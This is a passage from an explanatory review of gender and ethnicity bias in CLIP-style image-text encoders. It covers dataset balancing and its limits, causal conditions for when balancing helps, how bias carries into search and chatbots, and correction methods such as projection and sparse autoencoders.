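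Balancing only some of the proxies can strengthen a link, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn. Suppose "uniform" leans towards women by 0.075. This cancels the lean of "machine" towards men, since 0.8 × 0.075 equals 0.6 × 0.10, and "pilot" is neutral. A developer who balances machines but not uniforms would make "pilot" lean towards women by 0.06. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' own list of 42 proxies includes "machine", "helmet" and "headset", but not "uniform" or "cockpit".

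The toy case assumes that the embedding of "pilot" is computed in a fixed way, but training can change how a real encoder computes it. If the embedding is closer to those of men than of women, photographs of female pilots are harder to match with their captions, and training reduces the difference. This correction is probably weakest for rare words because they appear in few training examples.

### Opposite biases in images and captions

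The table lists the eight image-text pairs Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use to show how merged labels can hide bias. A 1 means the group or occupation is present.

| Pair | Group, image | Job, image | Group, caption | Job, caption | Group, either | Job, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
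| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot1}\,n_{\cdot0}}},$$

where $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs with both the group and the job, $n_{10}$ the number with only the group, and so on. The terms under the root are the totals for each label. The image labels give (2 × 4 − 2 × 0)/√(4 × 4 × 2 × 6), or 0.58. The caption labels give −0.60, and the merged labels give exactly zero.

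A CLIP-style model learns by matching images with captions, so correlations between the two sources also matter. In this example, the correlation is −0.26 between the group in the image and the job in the caption, and 0.15 between the group in the caption and the job in the image. A developer who looked only at the merged labels would miss all four correlations.

Checking only the captions can also miss gender associations. Suppose that 1,000 captions contain "nurse", that 100 of them also mention a woman and 100 a man, and that the other 800 don't mention gender. The captions are balanced, but if 640 of those 800 photographs show women and 160 show men, "nurse" is paired with 740 women and 260 men, and the model can learn the stereotype from the pictures.

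Merging labels from the caption and the image can also make a mislabelled example look gender-balanced. In one of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' examples, the caption describes a male doctor asleep on a couch, but the image classifier labels the person as a woman. The merged label records both a man and a woman with the occupation "doctor", although the photograph shows one person.

### Wrong labels and missing groups

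Even a small error rate can undo much of the balancing when one group is far more common. Suppose a dataset has 900 male pilots and 100 female pilots, and a classifier labels 5 percent of the men as women but makes no other mistakes. It labels 855 pilots as men and 145 as women. A developer who keeps 145 pilots from each label gets 190 men and 100 women, so the dataset is still about two-thirds male.

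An error rate of five percent is realistic, since Girrbach and colleagues' gender classifier had that rate on one outside collection, though it never confused men with women in their own check. For ethnicity, people and software disagreed most often about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian, so balancing any of these groups would leave substantial error.

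Balancing also doesn't help a group that the labels have no category for. Girrbach and colleagues left out non-binary people partly because labels for them are scarce. Even in FACET, which has human annotations, fewer than 1 percent of the gender labels are "nonbinary". A developer who balances only men and women could leave non-binary people linked to an insult, and couldn't detect the link with the same labels.

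Balancing can miss combinations of groups in the same way. For example, 100 pictures of homemakers might show 40 Indian women, 10 Indian men, 10 White women and 40 White men. Half of the people are women and half are Indian, so gender and ethnicity each look balanced, but Indian women appear four times as often as Indian men. Hamidieh and colleagues found that one CLIP-style model did link "homemaker" mainly with Indian women. M4 could balance such a combination only if the developer listed it as a group of its own.

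### Earlier evidence from photographs and words

Researchers had seen bias survive dataset balancing before anyone tried balancing on CLIP-style models. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to recognise objects in COCO and actions in imSitu. They then tested how well a second model could guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the classifier's output scores. Random guessing would be right half the time.

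| Data | Gender guessed from true labels | Gender guessed from model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

After balancing, the true labels barely predicted gender, but the models' outputs still did, especially on imSitu. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose men and women appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but many of those pictures include children, who appear more often with women in other pictures. The model could then treat children as evidence of cooking and apply the cooking label to women too often. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of objects, so a developer can't balance everything else in its photographs.

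The comparison between the data and the models somewhat exaggerates the problem because Wang and colleagues guessed gender from yes-or-no labels in the data but from numerical scores in the models. Those scores can carry more information than the labels, even when the final labels are fair. Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and the classifiers became less accurate.

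Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word embeddings. They tested two methods for removing gender, one that edits finished embeddings and one that changes how a model learns them. Both target a "gender direction" based on the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she". Afterward, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

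To measure the bias that remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that were most gender-biased before treatment and grouped their treated embeddings into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5 percent accuracy for one method and 85.6 percent for the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 and 96.5 percent accuracy, respectively.

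The experiment shows that a bias score can fall to zero while the similarities between words still sort them by gender. An image-text encoder could presumably have the same problem, and tests that compare each occupation only with photographs of men and women would miss it. The experiment doesn't test data balancing, however, because these methods changed the embeddings or the training procedure, not the text. Balanced text might also have moved "nurse" away from "receptionist".

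Photographs contain so many cues to gender that removing them all is impractical. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers on altered photographs from COCO. They scored each classifier by how often it could tell which was which in a random pair of pictures, one of each gender, so chance is 50 percent. With the person completely covered by a rectangle, the score was still 70.8 percent. A classifier given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each picture scored 58.0 percent.

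The colour result probably reflects what people are doing in the pictures, since many pictures of men show grassy sports fields while many pictures of women are close-ups. A score of 58 percent makes colour a weak cue, and Meister and colleagues don't assume that every such cue makes a model unfair. A cue has to predict both gender and the concept in question to act as a proxy, so grass could connect men with "footballer" but is unlikely to connect them with "accountant".

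### A causal definition of the problem

Since nearly everything in a photograph may be related to gender, a developer has to decide which relationships a model may use. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, propose a test based on cause and effect. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label to predict, and $Z$ an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction. They write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if the attribute had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

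$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. For a photograph of a male pilot, this means that the score for "pilot" would be the same if a woman had sat in the same cockpit in the same uniform.

Nobody can observe that second photograph, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Here the label causes the features, because being a pilot causes a person to wear the uniform. An invariant model must then satisfy equalized odds, which means it gives male and female pilots the same distribution of scores, and likewise male and female non-pilots.

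In other tasks the features cause the label, as when the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful. If a hidden common cause links the votes to an irrelevant attribute, an invariant model's scores must be independent of the attribute overall, which is called demographic parity. The association bias measure for CLIP-style models follows demographic parity. When men and women in the test set are pilots equally often, a model that satisfies equalized odds also has no association bias. However, a model can pass either test without being counterfactually invariant.

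Unwanted links can also come from selection, when an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the label and the attribute. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that only includes films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in the dataset. A CLIP filter that keeps female nurses more often than male ones would similarly link nursing with women. Running such a filter after balancing the data could therefore bring back a link that balancing had removed.

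### When balancing works, fails or does harm

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use this causal framework to work out when balancing helps. They study joint balancing, which gives each example the weight

$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}.$$

In the earlier set of 100 photographs, 24 of the 60 men and 4 of the 40 women are engineers. Each male engineer gets a weight of (0.28 × 0.60)/0.24, or 0.7, each female engineer 2.8, each other man 1.2 and each other woman 0.8. Engineers then make up 28 percent of each gender's total weight, but men still have 60 percent of the overall weight. Unlike M4, this formula removes association bias without changing representation bias.

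Schrouff and colleagues prove that training on jointly balanced data gives the best possible model among those that don't rely on the unwanted link, if two conditions hold in the original data. A picture's core features are the parts that depend on the occupation but not on gender.

1. Among people of the same gender, the rest of the picture gives no information about the occupation or its core features.
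2. Among people with the same occupation, the core features are equally common for men and women.

Their experiments used simple data in which they could control these relationships. Most involved handwritten digits with coloured noise at the top, and the model had to decide whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. One used Amazon reviews with altered spellings. The table shows accuracy on test data without the unwanted link, after balancing.

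| Relationship in the data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Digit linked to noise colour only | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Review text causes the helpfulness rating | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digit also linked to an unbalanced green cross | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Noise colour depends on both the digit and the attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the first case, where worst-group accuracy had been 38.0 percent without it. It also removed most of the unwanted link in the reviews, but accuracy on data like the model's training data was 57.4 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for a model trained on data balanced only by rating. The green cross is a proxy, like the machines in the pilot example, and shows how a link can persist even when the label and the attribute are perfectly balanced.

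The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 100 pilots in each group, and machinery appears in the photographs of every pilot, 300 other men and 100 other women. If the model can detect only machinery, its best estimate is that each person pictured with it has a one-in-three chance of being a pilot, since 200 of those 600 people are. The average estimated probability is then 0.133 for men and 0.067 for women, although exactly a tenth of each group are pilots. If machinery appeared with 200 other men and 200 other women, both averages would be 0.10.

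The last row of the table is harder to fix because a single feature depends on both the label and the attribute. In a mathematical example from Schrouff and colleagues, half of the cases have the label, half have the attribute, and the two are independent. The model's only input is a feature that is present whenever a case has the label, the attribute or both. In photographs, the label might be "pilot", the attribute "man", and the feature short or tied-back hair, if all the men and all the pilots had it. Two-thirds of the people with such hair would be pilots, so the model would give every man a 2/3 probability of being a pilot. Women would average 1/3, because only the female pilots have the feature. A developer would have no other concept to balance, and would need a different method or more informative features.

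Balancing a dataset on only one variable can unbalance it on another. Suppose a dataset has 100 nurses, all women, and 300 other people, 100 of them women, so that women are half of the total. If a developer balances the topics by keeping all 100 nurses and a random 100 of the others, about 133 of the remaining 200 people, or two-thirds, are women. Limits on the number of image-text pairs per search term, such as those used to build the training data for OpenAI's CLIP and MetaCLIP, could change the share of women in this way, although nobody designed them to.

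Joint balancing can also interfere with corrections made during training. In the review task, the core features are independent of the irrelevant attribute before balancing but not afterwards. If the developer then penalises the model for any dependence on that attribute, the penalty can also remove useful information about the label.

### Whether web data meet the conditions

Web photographs probably violate both conditions. Girrbach and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe each person in LAION-400M, then identified the topics most strongly associated with each combination of gender and ethnicity. Middle Eastern men were associated with firearms and the military, White men with hockey and car racing, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. Some of these topics also help predict a person's job. An ice rink, for example, makes "hockey player" more likely for a man or a woman,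 which breaks the first condition. The descriptions may include the vision-language model's own stereotypes, but these are unlikely to explain all of the patterns.

The second condition requires male and female athletes, for example, to look equally athletic in photographs. In COCO, Meister and colleagues found that the poses most typical of men showed someone active and small in the frame, while those most typical of women showed someone larger and standing still. They didn't compare people with the same occupation, so this is only indirect evidence. But if the difference holds among athletes, the visual signs of being an athlete are more common in pictures of men even when the dataset has equal numbers of male and female athletes.

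The direction of causation probably also differs between words. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume that occupation, gender and proxies cause both the image and its caption, which is reasonable for "pilot". But for "suspicious" or "beautiful", the caption's author may be judging the person from the picture, which is more like the review task. Balancing might then reduce the unwanted link but lower accuracy more than it would for words like "pilot".

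Balancing can still help when the conditions are violated, because they are sufficient but not necessary. Schrouff and colleagues also tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but only 7 percent of the men have blond hair. Training an image classifier on balanced data raised its accuracy on the worst group from 31.4 to 67.4 percent, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9 percent. Further tests suggested that another factor, or several small ones, caused the remaining gap. These were ordinary image classifiers trained on a few thousand pictures, so the size of the improvement may differ for CLIP-style models.

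### Indirect links in CLIP-style models

The clearest evidence of proxies in CLIP-style models comes from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments, in which balancing proxies further weakened the default preference for "man". It also increased job bias, so the experiments don't confirm that machines keep pilots linked to men. A more direct test would compare three models trained on data with pilots balanced. One model's data would also have machines balanced, and another's would have an equally common but unrelated concept balanced. If machines are a proxy, only balancing machines should further weaken the link between pilots and men.

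Balancing every possible proxy isn't realistic. With the 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity and the 2,261 social categories that Girrbach and colleagues studied, M4 would have to balance 31,654 group-concept pairs, before adding any objects or scenes. The upper bound on the number of examples M4 needs grows with the fourth power of the number of pairs, so doubling the list of concepts multiplies that bound by 16. M4 may need far fewer examples in practice, but a longer list also makes the constraints more likely to conflict.

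Girrbach and colleagues' data could help developers choose which proxies to include. They suggest that future work use label propagation to measure the bias that comes from indirect co-occurrence. This method spreads a known value from each word to the words that often appear with it.

One simple way to measure indirect association would be to take a weighted average of a word's own share of female images and the average share for its neighbours, the words that usually accompany it. Suppose "hangar" appears equally often with men and women, but its neighbours, such as "engine" and "mechanic", average 20 percent women. If the neighbours have a weight of 0.3, the adjusted share for "hangar" is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 41 percent. Researchers could check whether adjusted shares predict a model's bias better than direct ones. If they do, the neighbours are likely proxies for gender, which researchers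 could test by retraining a model without the links between a word and its neighbours.

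## Downstream systems and correction after training

Because developers can't balance every proxy, an encoder trained on web data will keep some social associations. How much these matter depends on the downstream system, the application built on the encoder. An image search engine compares the embeddings directly, while a visual chatbot passes them through newly trained layers and a language model before answering. Studies of the two kinds of system have produced results that seem to conflict.

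### Search with an unchanged encoder

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether associations in the embeddings show up in search results without further training. They used two OpenAI CLIP models, one small and one large, and Salesforce's BLIP-2. They took portraits from a database in which people state their own race and gender, and blended those of people from the same group to make 1,000 images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men.

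For each portrait, the researchers first measured whether its embedding was closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words, each in a sentence such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how pleasant people had rated those words. They computed the rank correlation between the two scores across the 1,000 portraits of a group. The correlation is 1 if both scores rank the portraits in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

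The correlation averaged 0.81 over all models and groups. For three variants of the test, which started from text instead of images or measured group membership instead of pleasantness, the averages were between 0.78 and 0.91. The paper's main figure of 0.83 is the average of 114 correlations, including 42 baselines, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Without them, the average is 0.82.

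A high correlation isn't surprising, because both scores come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues respond that its strength varied between groups. In one test of BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. The correlations confirm that nothing in the search process removes the associations. However, each one compares portraits within a single group, so it doesn't measure the gap between groups, such as Black and White women. It also depends only on rank, so it doesn't show how much fairer the results would become if better training data weakened the associations.

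### Chatbots built on an encoder

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied CLIP models built into a larger system that is then trained further. From 29 public CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They connected each model's image encoder to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, through a two-layer network that converts image embeddings into input for the language model. They trained only this network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions with answers. The data and settings were the same each time, so only the encoder differed.

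The researchers measured each encoder's bias by its skew in image search and by how evenly it found the right captions for different groups. For the finished chatbots, they measured gaps between groups in the quality of answers and captions, and how far the chatbots exaggerated links between groups and particular answers or words. They calculated 28 correlations between the two sets of scores, and none was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The strongest was 0.61, between an encoder's ethnicity bias and its chatbot's skin-tone bias (p = 0.06).

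With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. But a strong and general effect would probably have appeared in at least one of the 28 attempts.

Ramos and colleagues think the connector's training removes most differences between encoders, because every connector has to produce input that suits the same fixed language model. To test this, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in each model, then compared the resulting lists between models. The average cosine similarity between lists was 0.940 for the encoders and 0.994 after the connectors.

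The score of 0.994 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because it leaves room for differences in bias. Suppose one model rates the similarity of three pairs of images at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and another rates the same pairs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The models disagree about which pair is most alike, but the cosine similarity between their lists is 0.995. Even if the chatbots did converge, they could have converged on the same stereotypes.

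Differences in the amount of later training probably explain most of the conflict between the two studies. In search, the embeddings determine the result directly. In a chatbot, the connector can learn to ignore some of the encoder's output, and the language model adds its own associations. Earlier work that Ramos and colleagues summarise fits this explanation. Wang and Russakovsky found that a vision model's original bias affected later tasks only when the new training data was scarce or biased. For language models, Steed and colleagues found that the new data mattered more than the original model.

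Neither of the two 2025 studies varied the amount of later training, and they differ in their measures and sample sizes. The models that Ramos and colleagues used also differ in architecture, dataset size and length of training, so their results don't show what happens when a developer deliberately balances the data. A better test would use the two SigLIP models that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained, one with balancing and one without. Researchers could join both to the same language model and train the connectors for different lengths of time to see whether the benefit of balancing lasts.

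### Bias overall and within one kind of picture

A correlation may also be hard to find because one score can't describe an encoder's bias on every kind of picture. Ramos and colleagues compared a global view of a whole dataset with local views of similar images within it. For each of the 29 models, they sorted 4,614 web photographs of people into six clusters by embedding, then looked for images that all the models grouped together. This produced five groups of at least 100 images: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars.

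Of the 29 models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. The rank correlation between the models' overall gender bias and their bias within a group of images was 0.59 for watermarked photographs but only between −0.12 and 0.29 for the other groups. Chance could account for some of this, since a group of 100 images contains few men or women to compare. Still, a company that runs a search engine for musical instruments should test candidate encoders on its own pictures rather than choose one by its overall bias score.

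### Subtracting a group direction

A developer who finds bias in a finished encoder can correct the embeddings without retraining the encoder. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, a 2023 paper, applied an older idea from word embeddings to CLIP. If $g$ is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of gender, the corrected version of an embedding $v$ is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot g)\,g,$$

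where $v\cdot g$ is the amount of $v$ that lies along $g$. This operation is called projection.

Suppose embeddings have only two directions, one for "doctor" and one for gender, and that "doctor" is at (0.96, 0.28), "male doctor" at (0.8, 0.6) and "female doctor" at (0.8, −0.6). "Doctor" then has a similarity of 0.94 with the male phrase and 0.60 with the female one. Subtracting the gender part from "doctor" leaves (0.96, 0). Rescaled to length 1, this embedding has a similarity of 0.80 with both phrases.

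Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, point out that some methods remove everything in phrases such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", including the part about doctors. In the example, this would leave nothing. They instead remove the direction given by the difference between the two phrases, (0, 1.2), which contains only gender, and they keep some of the gender part to limit the loss of accuracy. Their method needs no training or labelled photographs, though it uses GPT-5 to write several phrasings for each group.

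Lian and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are one minus the cosine similarity between the original and corrected embeddings of an image and a text, the similarity between that image and text can't change by more than

$$\sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}.$$

This guarantee is loose. Removing all the gender from "doctor" in the example gives a loss of 0.04. If the image embedding changed by the same amount, the limit would be 0.57, nearly twice the 0.3 similarity that LAION required of a matching pair. Real changes are probably much smaller, but the proof alone doesn't ensure that the model stays accurate.

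Removing one direction is also not enough to remove gender from real embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained a simple classifier to guess gender from a small CLIP model's embeddings of faces, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. The table shows how often new classifiers guessed each attribute correctly afterwards. Chance accuracy for gender is 50 percent.

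| Gender directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Removing gender hardly affected race or age, but other attributes were harder to separate. Removing ten directions for age lowered accuracy to 55.5 percent for gender and 30.8 percent for race.

Removing five directions reduced this model's skew in image search from 0.172 to 0.070, and it found the right images as often as before. But when the model labelled people's occupations in FACET photographs, the average gap between groups fell by only 14 percent. Clothes and tools may have acted as proxies, or directions learned from cropped faces may not work as well on whole bodies.

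Zhao and colleagues also corrected image generators. They had Stable Diffusion XL generate ten pictures of a person in each of 83 occupations, without specifying gender. On average, the more common gender made up 83.3 percent of the pictures before the correction and 78.7 percent after it. An unbiased generator would average about 62 percent, because ten random pictures rarely split evenly. The correction therefore removed only about a fifth of the excess over that baseline.

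### Correcting images and text together

Projection often changes only the text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to match images with text, because the image embeddings keep information that the text embeddings have lost. They trained one small network to estimate the biased part of either kind of embedding, then subtracted that part from both kinds.

The network's training has two aims. First, the biased parts of an image and its caption should show similar patterns of similarity to other recent examples. Second, captions that differ only in the group they name, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", should match the same images after correction. The table compares the results for gender in one CLIP model with those of two earlier methods.

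| Method | Skew, FairFace | Skew, UTKFace | Skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.31% |
| Projection of text only | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.07% |
| Deleting the most gendered entries of the embeddings | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.00% |
| Joint correction | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.05% |

Joint correction reduced the skew by almost two thirds on both sets of faces and lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Most of the improvement seems to come from the caption pairs, since the FairFace skew was still only 0.095 without the first aim. The first aim mattered more for race, where dropping it raised the skew from 0.353 to 0.492.

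On FACET's whole-body photographs, the skew fell by only 7 percent, perhaps partly because the collection contains unequal numbers of men and women, which no change to the embeddings can correct. Whatever the cause, a large improvement on faces does not reliably predict results on ordinary photographs.

Another way to protect accuracy is to correct only the queries that need it. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses software that detects whether a query is sensitive to group membership and, if so, adjusts the encoder to favour a balanced set of results, then resets it. In a test on age, correcting every query reduced ImageNet accuracy to 53.98 percent, while correcting only the sensitive ones gave 70.36 percent with almost the same skew.

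The software recognised sensitive queries almost perfectly, but the test only required it to distinguish ImageNet from collections of photographs of people. Distinguishing "a nurse" from "a female nurse", where the user wants a particular gender, is probably harder. The method is also slow. A query took 4.5 milliseconds with the original model, 111 milliseconds when the software made no correction, and 467 milliseconds when it made one.

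### Suppressing features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. The entries in the list are called features. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

where $v$ is the original embedding, $\hat v$ is the rebuilt one, and $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises values other than zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to represent something specific, such as a beard or a child's face.

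An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained such networks on CLIP's image and text encoders. The one for images learned from 86,744 FairFace photographs without using their labels. The researchers then used the labels to find features that were active in nearly all photographs of one group but not in those of the others. They set the most active of these features to zero for each group, rebuilt the embedding, and mixed it with the original:

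$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the embedding unchanged, and setting $\alpha=1$ replaces it completely with the rebuilt version. The table shows gender skew on FairFace and accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories that are easy to tell apart.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy, image encoder corrected | Skew | Accuracy, text encoder corrected | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
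| 0 | 99.5% | 0.188 | 99.1% | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 0.162 | 99.1% | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 0.142 | 98.5% | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 0.117 | 96.3% | 0.092 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 0.106 | 87.8% | 0.132 |

For the image encoder, a setting of 0.6 reduces the skew by about a quarter but raises the error rate from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, a noticeable loss on such an easy test. Full suppression reduces the skew by 44 percent, but the model then gets about four in ten pictures wrong. Correcting the text encoder works better up to a setting of 0.6, above which both accuracy and skew get worse.

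When An and colleagues suppressed random features in the image encoder at a setting of 0.6, the gender skew was 0.141, compared with 0.139 when they suppressed gender features. Nearly all of the reduction must therefore come from rebuilding the embedding, which blurs many details, including ones unrelated to gender, rather than from suppressing gender features. The choice of features mattered more for age, where the skew was 0.958 with random features and 0.832 with the selected ones.

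Rebuilding the embedding probably also causes much of the loss of accuracy, because a network trained on faces has learned little about trucks or churches. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids rebuilding by subtracting the selected features' directions from the original embedding, and reports that this preserves more of the model's performance.

The suppressed model also keeps most of its information about gender. A classifier could identify gender from 95.9 percent of the original image embeddings and, at a setting of 0.6, from 95.2 percent of the corrected ones. This is useful if people need to search for pictures of women, but further training could presumably bring the stereotypes back.

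The method also works on image generators and chatbots. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make the text embeddings in Stable Diffusion more gender-neutral. An and colleagues corrected the image encoder of InternVL2, a visual chatbot, and asked it yes-or-no questions about people's skills, occupations and character. The share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women fell by 40 to 50 percent, but the chatbot's score on a reasoning test also fell by 11 percent, from 537 to 478.

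This result helps interpret the experiment by Ramos and colleagues. Changing an encoder's features in a finished chatbot changes its answers, which shows that those features can affect what a chatbot says. The difference is that no training follows the correction, so the connector cannot adapt to it.

### Changing the data or the finished model

Filtering and later correction have different practical advantages.

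| | Changing the training data | Correcting a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A new training run, with 10 billion examples for the balanced SigLIP | Anything from no training to a few hours on one graphics processor, but some methods slow down every query |
| Reversing it | Requires more training | The developer can adjust the correction or turn it off |
| Group labels | None for content and quality filters, but balancing needs them for the whole dataset | Only the names of groups for projection, but labelled photographs for many other methods |
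| Unforeseen associations | A content filter may catch some by chance, but balancing covers only listed groups and concepts | Projection can affect links to any concept, but only for listed groups |
| Who can do it | Developers who train encoders | Anyone who can change the embeddings |

Correcting a trained model takes far less computing than retraining it from scratch. An and colleagues needed 1.42 hours on a graphics processor for the chatbot's autoencoder. Lian and colleagues call retraining from scratch impractical, although a short final round of training on balanced data can correct a default gender with less computing. But a developer needs to filter the data only once, and every later user of the encoder benefits.

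The ease of reversing a correction can also be a weakness, because users of an encoder released with a separate correction can leave the correction out. To restore the bias in an encoder trained on balanced data, they would need at least a short round of further training.

Projection can cover rare harmful words that balancing misses, because it removes the group's direction from all embeddings and developers don't have to identify the words first. A developer could also extend projection to non-binary people by writing phrases about them, without waiting for labelled photographs. This works only if the text encoder represents those phrases well, which is doubtful for groups that rarely appear in the captions. Neither projection nor balancing removes a link that arises through a proxy nobody has listed.

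The choice of correction often depends on access to the model. A company that uses an open encoder for image search can correct the embeddings itself, and the results should change at once because no further training follows. A chatbot developer has more reason to correct and test the finished system, since training the connector may undo an improvement in the encoder. A customer who can only send questions to someone else's chatbot is limited to adding an instruction to each one, such as a request not to judge people by their race or gender.
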